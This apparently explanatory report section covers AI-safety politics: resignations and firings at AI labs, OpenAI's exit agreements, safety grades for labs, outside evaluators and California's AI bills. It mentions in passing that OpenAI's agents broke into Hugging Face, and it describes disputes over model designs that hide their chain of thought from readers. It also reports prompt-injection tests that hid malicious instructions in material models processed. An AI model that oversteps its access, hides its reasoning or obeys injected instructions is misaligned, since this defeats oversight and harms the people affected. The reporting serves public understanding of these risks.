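### Safety researchers who want something else

MIRI doesn't speak for the field, and its own staff didn't fully agree. In the January 2024 update, one colleague dissented, saying they thought research was still what MIRI did best and expected more over the next one to three years from influencing decision-makers at the companies than from hoping for major regulation. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

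In a book review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a wider split. Those he calls incrementalists want a moderate tone that keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one. Alexander notes that each side believes its message and also thinks it is better public relations.

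Others reject the estimates. In a long reply to MIRI's communications strategy, one critic put the chance of doom this century below 20 per cent, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80 per cent without a global pause. The critic expected AI to be very good for people now alive, and so thought a shutdown would be harmful as well as premature. The critic also complained that MIRI rarely makes predictions that others could check before the end of the world.

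Yudkowsky's standard answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. One commenter defended this by noting that climate scientists can predict something about 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another replied that a model of the climate in 2100 also makes predictions for 2040 and 2070, and that anyone would distrust it if it didn't. A third cited Leonardo da Vinci, who could see from birds that flight was possible long before anyone had a working design. That example is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but not that it would be lethal.

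People who agree about the odds can also disagree about policy. One LessWrong reader put the risk of doom at about 5 per cent and still considered AI by far the largest threat to humanity's survival. The reader thought the difference between 5 and 50 per cent mattered little in practice, and objected mainly to MIRI's approach to alignment, which they thought took too little account of how today's AI turned out to work.

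In May 2026, Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* compared MIRI's plan, which it called draconian, with the views of Pope Leo and of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The pope seemed to expect an important but fairly normal technology. Clark and MIRI both expected AI to transform the world, but Clark wanted people to prepare for that change and MIRI wanted governments to prevent it. The newsletter wrote of their disagreement that "the crux is factual more than ideological".

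## Resignations from AI companies

MIRI's staff could demand a halt without giving up a job at an AI company, but company employees who quit over the same belief usually lose a salary, future shares and any influence over how their employer builds its models. What they do next is also evidence for or against Gebru's suspicion that alarm about AI is mostly about control.

The table lists the departures that drew the most attention, by date. "Opposition" marks people who left because they objected to the race or to their company's part in it. "Rival" marks people who founded or joined another frontier developer. Unlike the others, the three researchers in the last row were fired by OpenAI.

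| Person | Company and role | Left | Reason, in their own words | Cost | What came next | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and others | OpenAI; Dario Amodei was vice-president of research | Late 2020 and early 2021 | AI needs "something in addition to just scaling the models up" | Senior posts at OpenAI | Founded Anthropic | Rival |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google; vice-president and engineering fellow | May 2023 | To "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" | Small, since he was 75 | Public warnings | Opposition |
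| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI; governance researcher | April 2024 | "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" | Risked most of his family's wealth | Founded a forecasting nonprofit | Opposition |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI; co-founder and chief scientist | May 2024 | A project "very personally meaningful to me" | His post | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Rival |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI; co-head of the superalignment team | May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | His post, for about two weeks | Joined Anthropic | Rival |
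| John Schulman | OpenAI; co-founder | August 2024 | To "deepen my focus on AI alignment" | Small | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | Rival |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI; adviser on readiness for AGI | October 2024 | To have more "ability to publish freely" | Future pay | Founded a nonprofit for auditing AI companies | Other |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI; safety researcher | November 2024, announced January 2025 | The AGI race is "a very risky gamble" | Future pay | Independent writing | Opposition |
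| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic; head of safeguards research | February 2026 | "world is in peril" | Future pay | Writing and poetry | Other |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI; research scientist | February 2026 | OpenAI is "building an economic engine" out of advertising | Future pay | Newspaper essay on her reasons | Other |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI; head of robotics | March 2026 | Military uses "deserved more deliberation than they got" | Future pay | Public statement | Other |
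| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind; alignment researcher | July 2026 | "I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" | Future pay | Public campaigning | Other |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic; head of a research infrastructure team | Late August 2026 | "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" | Future pay | Open letter to colleagues | Opposition |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic; pretraining researcher | September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | All his Anthropic shares | Left the industry | Opposition |
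| David Robinson | OpenAI; head of safety reports | About 1 October 2026 | The companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" | Future pay | Essay in The Atlantic | Opposition |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | OpenAI; safety researchers | 1 October 2026 | Balesni blames "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI" | Their jobs | Letter to OpenAI's board | Fired |

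Six people in the table left in opposition to the race, and only three of them (Kokotajlo, Adler and Robinson) worked on safety or governance. The other three, Hinton, Coxon and Zarkesh, had worked on making AI more capable. Several of the best-known safety researchers who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

### Leaving one company to start another

When the Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI, they disagreed with the company about method. Dario Amodei later explained that his group thought models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would never teach them good values. So they believed in scaling at least as firmly as OpenAI did.

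This case fits Gebru's account best, since alarm about one leading company led to the creation of another. A more generous reading is that the founders thought someone would build AGI whatever they did, and preferred that a careful company be in front. The founding is consistent with both readings, so it doesn't show which is right. The founders were not opponents of the race on either reading.

Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's alignment work on language models, left at about the same time as the founders of Anthropic, now a leading competitor in the race. He founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, rather than a rival company. Its testing team later became METR, now one of the main outside evaluators of AI companies' models.

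Sutskever objected to Altman having control of AGI, but not to building it. Before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Sutskever told three of its members that he didn't think Altman "should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* When Sutskever resigned six months later, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He soon started Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

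Leike was much harsher. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team reportedly never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because the problem was so urgent (quoted in Fast Company Middle East, *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*). Within about two weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic. His complaint was plainly sincere, but it concerned OpenAI's priorities, and he still thought a frontier company was the right place to work on alignment.

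Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by August 2024 after working on AGI safety, including co-founder John Schulman. Schulman also went to Anthropic, and said he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research. Critics within the safety community think such moves to Anthropic did harm. They argue that founding a "safety-first" lab that became a real competitor sped up the race so much that no safety work done there could make up for it.

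Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, supported the race, unlike some of his former colleagues. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two months later he published a long essay arguing that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, and he then started an investment fund based on the expectation that AI would advance quickly.

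### What OpenAI made its leavers sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release in which they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused stood to lose their profit participation units, which are claims on future profits that work much like shares. This included vested units, which employees had already worked long enough to own. For many people, the units were most of what OpenAI had ever paid them. The practice went back to at least 2019.

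Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, putting at risk equity that he valued at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, or roughly $1.7 million. He also told the journalist Kelsey Piper about the agreement, and she published the story in Vox within days of Leike's exit. Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known of the clause allowing OpenAI to cancel vested equity, and that the company had never taken back anyone's. Piper then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company.

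The episode makes it hard to interpret the silence of people who left earlier. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 without commenting publicly may have been happy with the company, or may have kept quiet because they needed the money.

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their own systems and have strong financial reasons to keep it to themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies for four commitments:

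1. to make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested money;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
3. to let current and former staff voice such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

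None of the four principles would slow a company down, and someone who wanted AGI next year could agree to all of them. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who signed, said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his own employers. The signatories' list of risks began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities, followed by misinformation and later extinction, so the first half overlapped with Gebru's concerns.

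### The price of a resignation

Giving up equity is a costly signal, and it helps to be exact about why. Roughly speaking, a person resigns in protest when

v + b > c,

where v is how much they value acting on their conviction, b is anything else they gain by going (a new job, attention, speaking fees) and c is what they lose. Someone with no conviction has a v of zero and leaves only if b alone is bigger than c. So an observer who can estimate b and c learns that v is at least c − b. A large sacrifice with little to gain implies a strong conviction, while a well-paid move to a competitor implies almost nothing.

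Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity, on top of his salary, when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He must have expected to gain little in return, because few people then became famous by leaving an AI company. OpenAI later gave way and he kept the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Leike probably gained about as much by leaving as he gave up. Hinton gave up little money because he was of retirement age, but he put his reputation at some risk by warning against the technology that had made him famous.

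Kokotajlo paid for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, but that doesn't show he opposed the AI race, since he could have wanted that freedom while hoping that a more careful company would build AGI soon. His later work is better evidence of his opposition. He founded the AI Futures Project, whose best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has a branch in which the race continues and nearly everyone dies.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff own none of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two more months would have taken him to early November, shortly before the company's shares began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he wasn't risking poverty. He criticized OpenAI in the same sentence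 as Anthropic, arguably more severely, which weakens any suspicion that he attacked Anthropic to benefit his OpenAI stake.

### Coxon's statement

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, so he had no special expertise in alignment, but unlike a safety researcher's career, his did not depend on the danger being real.

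Revkin (2026) reproduced Coxon's whole statement in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. In his experience, executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and speak more frankly in private.

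He then explained why he thought such people keep building, giving a different reason for each company. He thought many at OpenAI haven't properly taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes very well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must do it themselves, whatever the risk.

His two statements about belief are hard to reconcile, because people who haven't taken in the stakes can hardly be earnest believers in extinction by 2030. Perhaps he meant that OpenAI's staff accept that the danger is real but don't feel it. His account of Anthropic is more useful. If it is right, its employees want Anthropic to build superintelligence soon only because they expect somebody to, and they would have no reason to hurry if everyone else stopped. Whether that amounts to sharing the lab leaders'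 goal depends on what they do when there is a real chance to stop together. Until then, their daily work looks the same as that of people who simply want AGI.

Coxon also objected to who was making the decisions. He called entering what his colleagues termed the "endgame" a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues had made a similar complaint about unelected technology leaders. Coxon doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might take expensive measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start a training run for a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

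The ban he had in mind was temporary, and someone with the understanding he asked for might be willing to build AGI. His statement is therefore strong evidence that he doesn't want AGI as soon as possible, but it leaves open what he thinks of it in principle. His reason was fear that he and everyone he knows might die within a few years. He didn't mention digital descendants, settling the stars or a duty to future generations.

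In later interviews he was milder about Anthropic than the thread suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually lead it to skip steps in its oversight. He also said that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he regards the company's efforts as genuine but believes that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. On this view, Anthropic is irresponsible to take part in the race, however carefully it behaves.

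### The people who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to have one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are ‘gambling with our lives’*). He also said the company was trying its best and that the risk from current models was low.

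Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. He thought that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

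Coxon, who did not work on safety, quit, while three people who do work on it endorsed his description and kept their jobs. This makes it hard to use resignations to tell who believes in the danger. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree on the danger, the absence of a plan and Anthropic's good intentions. They differ on whether a worried person does more good inside the company. Whether or not Hubinger wants AGI soon, he can reasonably think that if Anthropic is going to build these systems anyway, someone should be working on the missing plan, and a critic can answer that his presence makes it easier for the company to go on and that staying also pays well.

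Staff who speak up may have disproportionate influence on a company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies are afraid their employees will conclude they are working for the bad guys, because a company with a bad reputation finds it harder to hire and keep the few people it needs. He wants more staff to object loudly and, if necessary, to quit and explain why. If this works as he describes, warnings from inside can restrain the race as well as advertise it, which is evidence against the common-effect claim. He offers an impressive-sounding track record, but it is hard to separate the effect of staff from that of journalists and outside campaigners.

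### The autumn of 2026

Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model. In an essay for The Atlantic he admitted that his announcement had become "something of a cliché" and blamed a culture of confidence, in which people assume they will solve problems as they arise. He wrote that an organisation that has incidents like OpenAI's "is no place to grow artificial minds" that could be smarter than people. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his two demands. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he has nuclear power plants in mind as the example to follow. He also wants no one to create systems much more capable than today's until new science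 can ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved. Taken literally, the second demand would halt the development of such systems for an unknown length of time. OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang grew out of a technical dispute about AI models' written reasoning. Since late 2024, the leading models have written out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it, and investigators used it to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some new designs would let a model reason for longer without writing as much down. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper calling for companies to preserve the chain of thought, and in August 2026 Balesni helped write an internal proposal that companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide it.

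On 1 September a technology news site reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that showed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected three of its researchers of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. He denies leaking anything to reporters, and the three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

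OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company wouldn't be more specific. The researchers say they were given different reasons. Korbak says he was fired for communicating with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says she was fired for opening an executive's email, and that she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to it almost a year earlier. Wiblin thinks the explanations are weak and probably pretexts. That may be right, but a company that really suspected a leak might also refuse to reveal what it knew, and outsiders can't check either account.

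The three had asked for less than a halt, since a company could keep its scratchpads readable and still race. Wang went further, saying that AI development was moving too fast, and she had signed the employees' petition in July. Korbak's work also contributed indirectly to another departure. He was on the OpenAI team that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Coxon, who resigned less than two weeks after METR's report came out, said it was a turning point for him.

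Zarkesh had quit Anthropic in late August but explained himself only at the end of November, a week after its shares began trading. He had joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and then led an infrastructure team. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, believes that the company was founded on a sincere idea and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. His criticism is about where the idea leads:

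1. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead is an altruistic act.
2. Any safety measure that might make it fall behind then has to clear a very high bar.
3. The less Anthropic trusts its competitors, the easier its own speed is to justify.
4. So the company, and employees whose self-respect depends on doing good, have a motive to go on thinking badly of OpenAI and China.

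According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks the company has sped up the race considerably, partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google and partly because Chinese developers learn from its models' outputs. He also credits it with sacrifices, such as letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next big training run.

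This former Anthropic researcher's view is unusually good evidence for the common-effect claim because he did the work and liked his colleagues, but it is still one man's judgement of a counterfactual. His remedy is cooperation, and he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he now thinks he had been too prejudiced against Altman.

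Coxon had noticed the same distrust, which makes the observation more credible. The distrust may be motivated reasoning, but people at Anthropic who distrust OpenAI can point to the exit agreements, and now to three colleagues whom OpenAI fired after they spent months pressing for outside scrutiny.

### Other reasons for leaving

Some resignations that newspapers treat as AI safety departures had little to do with the race. Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she compared the company's direction to Facebook's and feared OpenAI would end up exploiting what people had confided to the chatbot. Kalinowski resigned over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon but expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team", according to Gizmodo.

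Turner left Google DeepMind in July for a similar reason. Google had signed a Pentagon deal that, in his view, set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Before leaving, he won more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. By the time he spoke to NDTV, for *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he was also arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own. His views place him among the race's opponents, but he quit over the Pentagon deal.

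The resignation of Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, is the vaguest case. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one, and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry, and in *Why I Left Anthropic* he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye and hadn't expected so many people to read his letter. Brundage's resignation is also a borderline case. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI, but he left mainly to publish freely and work on questions that concern the whole industry.

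### Who is missing from the table

No one knows what share of worried employees resign. Zvi's estimate of the share of Anthropic's staff who signed the July petition implies a workforce of about 5,400. Sharma, Zarkesh and Coxon are three people out of those thousands, which fits Zarkesh's remark that few people leave. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about sixteen of the roughly thirty people who had been working on AGI safety remained. That is a large loss, but it includes people who went to Anthropic for ordinary career reasons, and the figures are one former employee's estimate rather than personnel records.

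Outsiders usually cannot tell what researchers who stay think of the race. Hubinger, Marks and Benton chose to speak, but a colleague who privately agrees with Coxon and says nothing looks the same as one who thinks he is talking nonsense. People who turned down jobs at these companies because of the race do not appear in a record of resignations, although they may have given up as much as those who resigned.

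Secrecy distorts the record further. OpenAI's old agreements silenced an unknown number of people for at least five years. Korbak says that since the October dismissals, former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Even people who speak freely after leaving can't describe unreleased models, which readers would most want to know about.

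Journalists and social media users then choose which of the remaining cases get attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares their reach: about 1 million views for Sharma's letter, 6.1 million for Leike's post and more than 100 million for Coxon's. Coxon was the most junior of the three. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to him, and that people find a spreading claim plausible partly because they keep seeing it. He points out that this can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one.

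By February 2026, a commentator quoted by PC Gamer was calling the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" and naming Leike, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Schulman and Christiano as its authors. Three of the five had gone on to a frontier company. Quieter moves get much less attention. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) mentions several former OpenAI staff who had moved to Anthropic. VKTR's article about Sharma gives one sentence to Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who left Anthropic to "start something new", and the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who left it for OpenAI.

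## Criticism of AI companies by safety organisations

Most of the people who resigned criticised a company once, as they left, while safety organisations outside the companies have criticised the same few firms for years. These organisations give up less by criticising than an employee does by resigning, because they have no job there to lose. But some have also fought the companies over laws and legal documents, which shows more about their interests than signing a letter does.

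### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The best-known ratings come from the institute behind the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition and grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute works in four steps:

1. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that they send to each company.
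2. They sort the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter from A+ to F in the domains they know. Each expert decides how much weight an indicator deserves.
4. The institute turns the letters into numbers (4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A and so on down to 0 for F), averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the domains.

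The institute does not seem to round scores up to the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+, although the institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place and a C everywhere else.

The Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, in 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic got a C and the others got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum account quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A United Nations University article adds that Meta got an F and xAI a D-. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the scores for summer 2025, and its two-page summary from July 2026 lists the new grades beside those from the previous winter.

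| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
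| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The indicators and the panel change a little each time, so small movements mean nothing, but xAI's fall is large enough to matter. 2026 was the first time it didn't answer the survey, and the graders cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

The companies scored worst on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. Several graders thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were rushing to build AI that improves itself and might permanently lose control of it, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The graders also criticised four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented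 this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

If safety researchers only wanted AGI to be built by people who share their concerns, we would expect them to grade Anthropic leniently, since its staff talk about risk much as they do. The institute's graders didn't, at least on the question they care about most. But the institute's recommendations are mild. It wants measurable thresholds, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and a company could adopt all three and still build AGI as fast as it liked. Restoring the promise to pause is the only recommendation that might slow a company down. The institute's call for a prohibition is therefore much stronger evidence than its grades against the claim that safety researchers and lab leaders share a goal.

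The ratings partly address the older complaint that the institute ignores present harm. Nine of the 37 indicators concern present harm, including two that the institute added in 2026, on serious incidents and on military use. Graders marked companies down over lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians during the American campaign against Iran. But no indicator covers data workers' pay or artists' consent, two of the things Gebru and her colleagues had asked for. The institute admits that it probably understates present harm.

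### What the grades can't show

The institute has to assume that companies tell the truth about themselves. A firm that publishes a lot will tend to score well, and outsiders can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral and three of the other firms in the bottom half publish models for anyone to download.

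Two of the ten indicators on information sharing also favour the institute, because they record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement. Several graders are involved in the dispute themselves. Stuart Russell signed that statement, David Krueger initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that has been in open conflict with OpenAI since 2025. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades secret, so readers can't check whether Revanur marked OpenAI more harshly than the others.

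SaferAI's ratings are a poor check on the Future of Life Institute's, because SaferAI is also a safety nonprofit and the institute borrowed its indicators for one domain. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a better check because it comes from a university research centre with a different agenda. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because Stanford's researchers had made several indicators harder and added new companies. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The index measures openness, so IBM's score doesn't show whether its models are dangerous or even capable enough to be dangerous.

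### Evaluators who need the companies' permission

The Future of Life Institute can write freely about a company because it works mostly from public documents. METR and the British government's AI Security Institute need a company's cooperation to test its models before release and investigate incidents inside the company.

Payment and timing may both put pressure on outside testers. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, while other companies disclose little about whether their testers can publish freely. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted with its own use of a new model, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Almost no company lets independent reviewers check its internal safety evaluations.

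Access to OpenAI's staff didn't prevent METR from producing a damaging report on the Hugging Face attack. METR made its findings with their help, and the findings were embarrassing enough that Jacob Coxon called them a turning point. Access may have more influence on what evaluators ask for. METR publishes measurements and incident reports and leaves demands for a halt to others, and it is hard to imagine a company opening its systems to people campaigning to shut it down.

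Evaluators can also lose access, and the AI Security Institute had to regain it in October 2026, according to Zvi in *AI #190*. An evaluator that has lost access once has a reason to choose its words carefully, and outsiders never see what it leaves out. Employees have reason to be careful too, since Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him for communicating with METR. By November OpenAI was letting in what Zvi called "somewhat embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. They should see more than visiting testers do, but they will also depend more on the company.

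The security firm Gray Swan provides a small test of whether commercial ties influence evaluators. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, which covers 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also built 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. One test hid malicious instructions in material that a model was processing. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with only 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan's decision to publish Nvidia's result is reassuring about Gray Swan, but less so about evaluators in general, because anyone can test a released model and Nvidia had no access to withdraw.

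### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the safety organisations tried to turn their demands into law, and most of the large companies fought them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, whose sponsors included Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

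OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hold back innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Anthropic objected to parts of the first version and helped rewrite it, and Amodei then concluded that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill in a post on X, although xAI is silent on most policy questions.

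The companies were also divided internally over the bill. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading firms signed a statement supporting it, including some whose employers were lobbying against it. The statement was harder to sign than "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, which the employers endorsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in spring 2024, publicly criticised the company's opposition to the bill. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

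The companies had something real to lose from SB 1047, and the three largest developers apart from Anthropic worked to stop it. That is good evidence that their interests had diverged from those of the safety organisations, but little evidence about whether the bill's supporters wanted AGI. The bill would have let companies train whatever they liked if they followed a plan, so someone who wanted AGI soon but feared an accident could support it wholeheartedly. Musk supported it while running his own AI company.

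### Who has backed what since

Newsom signed a weaker successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and protects whistleblowers, but drops the audits and the liability for disasters. The company positions in the table come from the record the Future of Life Institute compiled for its graders.

| Measure | What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
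|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Vetoed | Cautious support after changes | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Signed | Endorsed | Disputed | Opposed through a trade group | No public position |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | None recorded | None recorded | Opposed by groups with ties to it | Opposed through trade groups |
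| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state rules, 99 to 1 | Opposed | In favour | Wanted federal leadership | In favour |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Passed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group |

OpenAI's position on SB 53 is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, says the company didn't oppose the bill and only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards". The institute's graders counted those comments as opposition. OpenAI had written to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer, which is at least an argument against state bills of this kind.

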